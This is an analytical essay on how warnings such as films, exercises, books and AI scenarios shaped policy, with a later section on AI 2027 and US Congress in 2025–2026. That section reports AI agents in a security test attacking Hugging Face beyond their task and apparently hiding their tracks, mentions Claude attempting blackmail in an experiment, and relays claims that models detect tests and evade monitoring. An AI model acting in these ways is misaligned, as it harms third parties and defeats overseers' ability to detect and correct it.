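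The link to the treaty is weak. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, two years before the broadcast. After seeing the film, he went ahead with the plan to put new American missiles in Europe, which made the Soviet Union leave the talks. The treaty came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader and accepted terms his predecessors had rejected. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

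The film may have had a smaller effect, by adding to Reagan's dread of nuclear war before he softened his language about the Soviet Union in early 1984. But his diary entry of 18 November also offers other reasons for the change. He had a "most sobering" briefing that day on America's plans for a nuclear attack. He also discussed with Shultz opening new channels to the Soviet Union, and wrote that its leaders were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to reassure them. The film, the briefing and his growing sense of Soviet fear all came within six weeks, and nobody can now measure how much each contributed.

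### WarGames

Reagan responded differently to another film that year, *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a world war. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) traces what followed, using interviews and documents from Reagan's presidential library.

The film *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, 15 months after his question, Reagan signed a classified directive on computer security,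 NSDD-145.

Vessey could answer quickly because other people had already considered the problem. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA was breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and assumed that others could do the same to America. His friend Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about networked computers in 1967, and that warning had been available inside the government for 16 years before it reached the president through the film. Ware had also advised the film's writers, and told them that some NORAD officers left a connection open so that they could work from home.

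The screening also depended on luck. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had known the Reagans since childhood because they came to his parents' dinner parties. He told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that he saw Nancy Reagan in a passing motorcade, signalled that he would call her, and arranged for the film to go to Camp David.

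New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* and Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare, Secrecy* both rely on Kaplan for this story, so they shouldn't count as further evidence. A declassified file does add to the evidence, with an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), and a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983.

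According to the routing sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 82 days after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The routing sheet doesn't mention *WarGames*. It notes that adding computers significantly changed the scope of the old directive and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

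This fits Kaplan's account, since computers were the new element and the group met within three months of the question. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that an agency wanting wider powers took advantage of a revision that was due anyway. Real hackers provided another reason to act. That summer, newspapers reported that the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. A House subcommittee held hearings on computer security that autumn, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) later found the directive broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations. The film probably made the directive come sooner and brought it to the president's attention, but some policy of this kind seems likely even without the film.

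The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government computer systems. It directed the government to encourage, advise and sometimes help private companies, which is milder than Kaplan's account that it put the agency in charge of business and personal computers as well. Representative Jack Brooks still objected to giving a spy agency a role in domestic computer security, and Congress passed a law overriding that part of the policy. The dispute was mainly about who should be in charge, since GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose.

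The government seems to have formed the committee that the directive created, because a policy in the committee's numbered series, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), came out in October 1986. The directive therefore had some practical effect before Congress changed it. MEL Magazine, however, says that privacy concerns stopped the committee from ever being formed.

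The two films are useful to compare because Reagan watched both. He had thought about nuclear weapons for years and interpreted *The Day After* in line with what he already believed, but he had no position to defend on computer security. *WarGames* also left him with a factual question that a general could answer in a week. *The Day After* left him with a sense of horror, which both he and his opponents could use to support their policies.

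### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former officials and others gathered at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington for Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Smallpox had killed about three in ten people it infected before vaccination eradicated it, and most Americans had little protection left. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

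The players began with about 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma and 12 million doses of vaccine. After 13 days of game time, the disease had reached 25 states, 16,000 people were ill and 1,000 had died. The vaccine was running out. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), by Tara O'Toole and two other designers of the exercise, reports that the players lacked both the vaccine and the information they needed to contain an outbreak.

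These figures depended on the designers' assumption, drawn from past outbreaks in Europe, that each infected person would infect ten others. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* in 2001 that the number would be between 3.5 and 6 before any control measures. Four rounds of infection multiply the number of new cases by 10,000 if each person infects ten others, but by only 625 if each infects five, so the players were rehearsing something close to a worst case.

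People involved in Dark Winter had direct access to senior policymakers. Nunn and Keating told a House subcommittee about the exercise in July 2001. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, has recalled briefing Vice President Dick Cheney on 20 September, nine days after the September 11 attacks. That autumn the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about 500,000 people, and that the government would offer the vaccine to a similar number of health workers, then to millions of other emergency staff.

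Dark Winter doesn't explain all of this. The government had ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise. From October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. By late 2002 the administration was preparing to invade Iraq, and some officials suspected that Iraq had kept samples of the smallpox virus. These events might well have led the administration to start the same programme without the exercise. Dark Winter may have mattered most in directing a general fear of terrorism towards smallpox, because scientists were less alarmed. In June 2002 the government's vaccination advisers had recommended vaccinating only around 20,000 health workers.

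Civilian vaccinations began in January 2003, but fewer than 40,000 health workers took part, about 8% of the original target. The vaccine contained a live virus that could cause serious illness, and in March doctors linked it to inflammation of the heart. Congress didn't create a scheme to compensate people harmed by the vaccine until April. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded in 2005 that officials had never fully explained why the programme was necessary. The armed forces vaccinated more than 450,000 people over roughly the same period, because they could order their members to take part.

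No smallpox attack came, and American forces found no smallpox weapons in Iraq, but that doesn't prove the programme was a mistake. Samuel Bozzette and colleagues calculated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2003 that vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives if the chance of a major attack on airports was above 0.2%, or if the chance of a smaller attack on a single building was above 22%. The kind of attack that people planned for therefore mattered as much as the evidence that one was coming, and an exercise built around a catastrophe naturally draws attention to the larger attack.

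The programme also took local health department staff away from other work. But some of the preparation later helped against mpox, a related disease. In 2022 health departments fought an mpox outbreak with a newer, safer vaccine that the government had helped develop for its smallpox stockpile.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) sold millions of copies in about 30 languages and reached more readers than most government reports do. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, scientists and officials concerned about long-term problems.

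The book described a computer model of the world called World3, which linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, industry grows until resources become hard to extract. More and more investment then goes into mining and drilling, and too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, farming loses the fertiliser and machinery it depends on, and population declines during the twenty-first century. The model avoided collapse only in runs where population and industrial output stopped growing.

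Much of the argument depended on exponential growth. If known reserves of a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, the reserves last:

years = ln(r × s + 1) / r

The book gave chromium as an example. Known reserves would last 420 years if use stayed constant, but only 95 years if use kept growing at 2.6% a year. At that growth rate, even five times the known reserves would last only 154 years.

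Economists attacked the assumption that use would keep growing. Robert Solow pointed out that the model had no prices. In a real market, a scarce metal becomes expensive, so people use less of it, recycle more and look for alternatives. If that stopped the growth in use, the chromium would last 420 years, even without new discoveries. In 1973, a team at Sussex University found that the collapse came much later or not at all if technology improved resource supply and pollution control by a small percentage each year. The book's defenders replied that nobody could guarantee such progress in every area at once.

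Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch member of the European Commission, saw the work before publication and was persuaded by its warning. In February 1972 he wrote to the Commission's president that Europe should stop making economic growth its main goal. The next month he became president. His colleague Raymond Barre opposed the idea, and French Communists used the letter to attack the European project. Mansholt had neither a workable measure nor enough allies, and he left office in January 1973 without having changed the policy.

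It is hard to find any government that limited growth because of the book. Rich countries did start saving energy after 1973, but the sudden rise in oil prices is enough to explain this. The book may have influenced environmental thinking without changing a particular law, for example by inspiring later writers and campaigners. Politicians mostly avoided associating themselves with it. In September 1983, Reagan told an audience at the University of South Carolina that there were no such things as limits to growth.

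### The ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer began with a short scientific paper that few members of the public ever read. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine (Cl), which destroys ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation:

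Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The claim was specific enough for other scientists to test, and it identified the products responsible.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could already switch to cheap alternatives. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and international talks moved slowly. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels above their station were roughly 40% lower than in earlier decades. On 16 September 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to stop almost all production.

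Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that when countries signed the treaty, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The negotiators therefore based the agreement on the broader theory that CFCs deplete ozone. The discovery of the hole still made the issue more urgent to the public and to politicians, and later measurements of chlorine over Antarctica helped to justify stricter limits.

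Commercial interests and the courts also played a part. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it accepted international limits and said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Critics suspect that it saw a chance to profit from replacing its own products. An environmental group had sued the American government in 1984 to make it decide whether to regulate CFCs further. These pressures depended on the scientific warning, because without it nobody would have had a reason to sue or to develop substitutes.

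The economics were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that following the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts to its CFCs alone, it would still gain $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. These estimates cover more than a century and depend on the monetary value assigned to a life, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if the estimates were far off.

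In the game between two AI companies, a company that paused alone got nothing. The United States faced almost the opposite situation with CFCs, so it could act without much confidence that other countries would too. The treaty also gave those countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

### Comparing the cases

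The judgements in the table are rough, especially in the last column, which rates the evidence that the work or warning led to a decision.

| Case | Who received it | How specific it was | Option available | Cost of acting | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | A mass audience and a president with firm views | General danger, no proposed measure | A nuclear freeze, which the president opposed | High | Weak |
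| *WarGames* | A president with no settled view, then expert staff | One weakness that officials could check | Revision of an existing directive | Low | Fairly strong for timing, weaker for the policy itself |
| Dark Winter | Former officials, Congress and the vice president | One disease, near its worst case | A known vaccine | Low for leaders, higher for health workers | Moderate for attention, weak for the programme |
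| *The Limits to Growth* | A mass audience and one sympathetic leader | Worldwide collapse over a century | An end to growth, with no agreed way to achieve it | Very high | Weak, with little policy change to explain |
| Ozone layer | Scientists, regulators, producers and negotiators | Named chemicals and a testable mechanism | Substitutes, some still in development | Low compared with the benefit | Strong |

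Audience size seems to matter little. The two works with the largest audiences have the weakest links to policy, although *The Day After* certainly affected how people felt. In the other three cases, officials could use a measure that already existed or that specialists knew how to develop, and decision-makers did not have to give up anything they badly wanted. A real event also helped in each of these cases: the Milwaukee hackers, the anthrax letters and the ozone hole.

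This suggests that writers of AI scenarios are more likely to succeed if they ask for inspection technology to be developed than if they ask for a stop to building more capable systems. The first request is like asking for a directive to be revised, while the second would require companies and governments to give up about as much as a nuclear freeze or an end to growth seemed to require. The easier request may still be the wrong one because, as Dark Winter illustrates, a frightened official with a ready option can adopt it whether or not the threat is likely.

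Five cases are too few to establish a rule from these patterns, which could be coincidences. Suppose a researcher lists ten features that have nothing to do with success, each equally likely to be present or absent in any case. A given feature has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the outcomes of all five cases. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%. A researcher who already knows the outcomes can also interpret an ambiguous feature, such as whether an option was "available", to match them.

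The cases are not independent either. Reagan watched both films, and his government negotiated the Montreal Protocol. All five cases are famous, and the accounts of several, like those of Shell and Mont Fleur, rely heavily on participants' memories. Less famous works would make a better comparison. Overpeck mentions others from the same few years, including *World War III*, a 1982 television series about a Soviet invasion of the United States, and *Testament*, a 1983 film about a Californian town dying of radiation. Hardly anyone credits either with a treaty or a directive, and historians have had little reason to find out which officials saw them.

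## How AI warnings have reached American lawmakers and officials

Between April 2025 and December 2026, American politicians learned about the dangers of advanced AI from the published scenario *AI 2027*, a pope, employees of the frontier companies and an attack by AI agents on another business. By the end of that period, Congress still had not passed a law to control the most capable models. Political scientists have long studied why some problems reach the top of a government's agenda while others wait, and their work helps in judging what the scenario contributed.

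### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon developed the best-known account of how new policies come about in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after nearly 250 interviews with people in Washington who worked on health and transport. He described three processes that run mostly independently. People notice problems through statistics, complaints or crises. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A new policy becomes likely when somebody connects all three during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

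The chance to pass a law after a crisis ends quickly, because the public loses interest or politicians do something small and feel they have dealt with the matter. By then it is probably too late to start drafting a bill.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one way a policy window opens. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a law the following year. Birkland also found that not all disasters have this effect. American earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. There was no comparable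 group for hurricanes, and they led to less change.

A scenario document could help before such an event by giving people an explanation, so that they recognise an odd incident as an early case of something worse, and by giving them a proposal. *AI 2027* offered an explanation but no recommendations. The AI Futures Project published its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026, two days before the attack that got Congress's attention.

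### What Vance said about the scenario

The most senior known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. Seven weeks after the scenario came out, Douthat interviewed him in Rome for a *New York Times* podcast (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Kokotajlo had been a guest on the same podcast shortly before. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but had not listened to the episode.

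Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up subject to Chinese AI. He was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs and more troubled by young people talking to chatbots instead of each other.

People who care about AI risk disagreed about what this answer showed. Some called it a complete failure for the scenario because Vance immediately brought up the arms race. They argued that officials forced to choose between a pause and losing to China will always reject the pause. Others replied that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade before *AI 2027*, so getting a vice president to treat a pause as an open question was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

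The dispute is about what Vance would have said if he had never read it, and one earlier statement gives a rough baseline. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. By May he was less certain. But he gave the Paris speech to governments and companies, whereas Douthat asked him to suppose that AI was already escaping control. A politician might speak differently on those two occasions without having changed his mind.

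His reply also fits the assurance game, if he was a player who doubted that the other side would stop. A reliable way to check whether China had stopped might therefore have changed his reply more than further evidence of danger.

A year later, in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, that urged restraint in developing AI. Vance, who is Catholic, said that what he had read of it sounded very profound, according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026). He had already accepted the Church's authority on the subject, telling Douthat that it was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. His policy seems to have changed little. In an interview with the commentator Michael Knowles, he argued that America must stay competitive with China while preventing AI from becoming a tool for social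 harm, as The Daily Wire's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision* reports.

### Congress before July 2026

*AI 2027* had no visible effect on the first big Senate hearing after its publication. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford compares two appearances by OpenAI's Sam Altman. When Joe Biden was president, the senators mainly discussed how to restrict AI, and Altman suggested an agency that could license powerful systems. In May 2025, they discussed how to build more of it, and Altman opposed that kind of control.

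A House hearing seven weeks later was different, although its title was also about the need for America to lead. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as humanity fighting a "rogue AI army" (hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced a bill to require advanced AI to follow human values and the law.

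One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The familiar one was with China, for commercial and military advantage. The other was towards superintelligence, and he said humanity was running it against time. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems, and for a narrow dialogue with China if such systems seemed close.

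Members also asked about AI systems doing their own research, and about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail. These topics all overlap with *AI 2027*, but that is weak evidence that they came up because of the scenario. Krishnamoorthi took his images of the danger from a 27-year-old film series and from a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker. Beall pointed to the warnings of prize-winning scientists.

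Such worries continued in April 2026, when a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI at which the discussion turned to human destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min's office. The members also had more ordinary concerns, such as federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots. They were worried months before any AI had attacked a company, but they did not agree on any measures.

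### The Hugging Face attack

On 11 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test began a three-day attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August report on the incident. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part. The agents also seemed to conspire to hide their tracks, according to Sanger and Volz's *New York Times* article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

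This event fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, nothing of its size had happened before, and it suggested that worse was possible. But nobody was hurt, few voters had heard of the victim, and the details came out over several weeks. OpenAI, METR and another research group published their full reports only on 26 August.

The incident made existing proposals more urgent. The dates in the table come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, which lists the main bills under discussion that September.

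| Date made public | Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Thune and Klobuchar's AI safety bill, now under revision | Make companies legally responsible for reducing harm from their models, according to reports of the new drafts |
| 23 July 2026 | Frontier Act | Require audits, license independent assessors, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
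| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to keep a way of shutting their advanced systems down |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's planned bill | Ban superintelligence permanently |
| 9 September 2026 | Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal standards institute develop ways to track and control AI agents |

The Frontier Act, which would create a new government office, had six sponsors from both parties. They introduced it three days after OpenAI traced the attack, so they had almost certainly drafted most of it earlier, which is how Kingdon thought policy usually works. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the clearest response to the incident, since its sponsors named Hugging Face as their reason for it.

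Even so, most of Congress did not react in July. Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that until September, many lawmakers thought about AI mainly because voters disliked the data centres companies were building nearby. Congress is usually away in August, which may explain part of the delay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic after four months. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next ten years above 10%.

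Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, mostly Democrats but also some Republicans, according to Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

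Coxon's post contained no new technical information. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and made a similar argument in *AI 2027* more than a year earlier. Sam Silverman, a communications adviser quoted in the reprint, thought that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Coxon also gave up shares in the company to speak, which made it harder to dismiss him as promoting a product. The Hugging Face attack had happened by then, so his claim that the companies might lose control of their systems no longer depended on speculation about the future.

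The resignation is a focusing event only in a loose sense, because it did no harm in itself and Coxon chose when to make it public. It may have served more as an explanation of the earlier attack. If so, the attack and the resignation each increased the other's effect, and credit can't be divided between them as if their effects were separate.

Neither event persuaded everyone. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, called the warnings a coordinated operation to scare the public. Birkland's work suggests such reactions are likely, because groups that are content with current policy have a reason to play down an event or question the motives of those who publicise it.

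Companies also saw an opportunity. In the week of the resignation, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, used Kingdon's term when he wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." OpenAI has publicly welcomed regulation. But an open window can also help those who want a weaker law, and the *Journal*'s reporters say AI companies have at times warned privately against rules they find too burdensome.

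### Kokotajlo's testimony

The attack did lead a Senate subcommittee on disaster management to hear from Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, on 30 September. Its chair, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had written to Altman that month to say the subcommittee was investigating the attack.

Kokotajlo's argument in his five-minute statement followed the plot of *AI 2027*, though he never mentioned it. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to automate AI research and have about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they succeeded, he said, they would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. The humans would be like the directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs to explain what was going on.

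He then gave three reasons why people may soon find it harder to notice that a system has the wrong goals:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative.
- The systems are getting good enough at hacking to cover up evidence of what they have done.

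The Hugging Face attack supports some parts of this better than others. The agents did things they knew were outside their task, even though they had been through alignment training and scored reasonably well on tests of it. But people noticed the break-in within days and traced it to OpenAI about a week after it ended, so it is not an example of undetectable misbehaviour. Kokotajlo presented it as a warning of what a more capable group of agents might get away with. Without his explanation, someone could just as easily have been reassured by how fast OpenAI identified the culprits.

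Hawley wanted the law to make clear when AI companies are liable for the damage they cause. According to a viewer who commented on the recording, Kokotajlo agreed this was necessary but thought it would not be enough, because companies have so much to gain from being first and penalties come long after the harm. The AI Futures Project had reached much the same conclusion about liability when it tested the policy against the crisis in *AI 2027*. This is a small example of scenario work preparing someone for a lawmaker's question.

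### What the White House did

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried instead that America might not win the AI race. Four days later he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". By then the heads of several AI companies had asked for AI development to slow down, and Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

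Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some officials saw a need to do more but were afraid to get ahead of the president. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, said that technology executives would call the president to complain about a possible new policy, and the administration would then change or drop it. A scenario could therefore have convinced officials at Garcia's level without changing what the government did.

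The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. Early in the summer, Trump signed an order that lets companies submit new models for a 30-day safety review. The order does not cover models that anyone can download. On 29 September he signed an accord with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

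Safety advocates had been asking for outside auditors, so the accord has some value. But it could also be the kind of small step that, on Kingdon's account, closes the policy window before politicians pass a stronger measure.

When Solender wrote, the House had only four days in session left before the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation could not be rushed. His party planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres instead.

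### The November elections and after

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an early estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

The polls do not show that AI warnings caused the opposition to AI data centres in the 2026 elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called the centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Most people did not want one in their community, and earlier polling had linked their doubts to the effects on the environment and local resources. Someone can object to AI companies on these grounds without thinking that AI might escape human control. However, CBS also found that people who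 expect AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to the centres.

Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, gave a different reason for the result. "We ran on affordability. We won on affordability," he said the next day, as reported in Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. Local votes on data centres are hard to interpret too. Most measures to restrict them passed, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of those were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning and approval rules. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its count is a fair reason not to treat these votes as a national verdict on AI.

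The elections still changed the third of Kingdon's processes. Democrats will chair every committee from January 2027, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. On the seat counts above, they need up to six Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. A measure that both parties like could get those votes, but a limit on how fast companies may develop AI looks much harder to pass.

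Democrats also disagree about how to begin. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI and says there is a perception that Congress has done nothing, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some of the senators who are about to run existing committees have not endorsed it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the commerce committee, opposes taking AI away from committees like his but hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Bernie Sanders still plans to propose a ban on superintelligence. He told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump might yet be persuaded because he changes his mind every day.

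By early December lawmakers had not agreed on what a bill should contain. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and the ability to shut a system down. Lawmakers had also not decided whether a federal law should replace the laws that several states have passed. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

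Rob Wiblin, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, thinks that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would persuade Trump or give Congress the votes to override him. He wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. He expects that after a serious disaster the public may want to punish AI companies, and that many of the lawmakers involved will know little about AI. Meanwhile, Congress could question company staff under oath, block nominees, or attach AI measures to budget bills that a president would find hard to veto.

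### Giving credit to a scenario

A scenario can get attention, change the words people use, and get its proposals adopted, but one effect does not always lead to the next. Even a widely supported proposal may never become law. The table shows these effects separately for *AI 2027* and for its authors' later work.

| Kind of effect | What had happened by early December 2026 | Link to the scenarios |
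|---|---|---|
| Attention | Vance says he read *AI 2027*, and a Senate subcommittee heard its lead author | Direct for Vance, uncertain for the Senate |
| Language | Politicians talk about superintelligence, rogue AI and loss of control | Possible, but other sources use the same terms |
| Proposals | Several bills include audits, assessments or shutdown powers | Some overlap with Kokotajlo's call for transparency, none with his limit on computing power for research |
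| Binding action | No federal law on frontier models, though several states have passed laws on AI | None shown |

There is good evidence only that the warnings got officials' attention, and most of it comes from one sentence by Vance. A White House adviser has also complained about *AI 2027*, so people there had at least heard of it. The senators' invitation to Kokotajlo is harder to interpret, because they may have wanted him for the scenario or because he had resigned from the company they were investigating.

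Of the apparent effects of scenario writing, shared language is the easiest to mistake for influence. In November the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) called on Congress to address the danger of automated AI research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*. An established think tank close to the Democrats now treats this as an urgent problem, but it could have got the idea from the scenario or from other sources. More than a thousand employees of the frontier companies had warned about it in their July letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic discuss it openly.

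Much of the response to the July attack would probably have been the same if nobody had written the scenarios. Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill 17 months before *AI 2027* came out, and members of Congress had heard about rogue AI from films and company research. OpenAI would still have reported the attack, and Coxon could still have resigned, since he did not need a scenario to know what his colleagues believed. Two House Democrats had discussed an AI committee with Jeffries in the week before Coxon's post. Wiblin credits the attack and the resignation with building more support in Congress than anything else. His organisation made a popular video about *AI 2027*, so he had good reason to credit the scenario if he thought it deserved it.

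The scenarios might have made a smaller difference. Congressional staff who had read *AI 2027* or taken part in its exercises may have understood the attack sooner and explained it to the people they work for. The scenarios could also have had the opposite effect, if a lawmaker had come to associate the subject with far-fetched stories and paid less attention to it. A transcript would not show either effect.

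A small contribution is also hard to detect when a law passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress has a 30% chance of passing a strong law by 2028, and would have had a 27% chance without the scenarios. If it passes one, the chance that the scenarios were necessary is (30 − 27)/30, or 10%, assuming that they never make a law less likely. The scenario writers could find lawmakers who had read the scenarios and voted for the law, even though there would be a 90% chance that it would have passed without them.

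Researchers could get better evidence by interviewing congressional staff soon, before those involved settle on a standard story, as seems to have happened with Shell and *The Day After*. They should ask where a staff member first came across an idea and mention *AI 2027* only afterwards, since some people will agree out of politeness that it influenced them. Researchers could also trace words, which would work best with unusual ones such as OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*. If that name appeared in a staff memo, it would almost certainly have come from the scenario. The word "superintelligence" in a bill is much weaker evidence, because it was the title of a well-known book in 2014.

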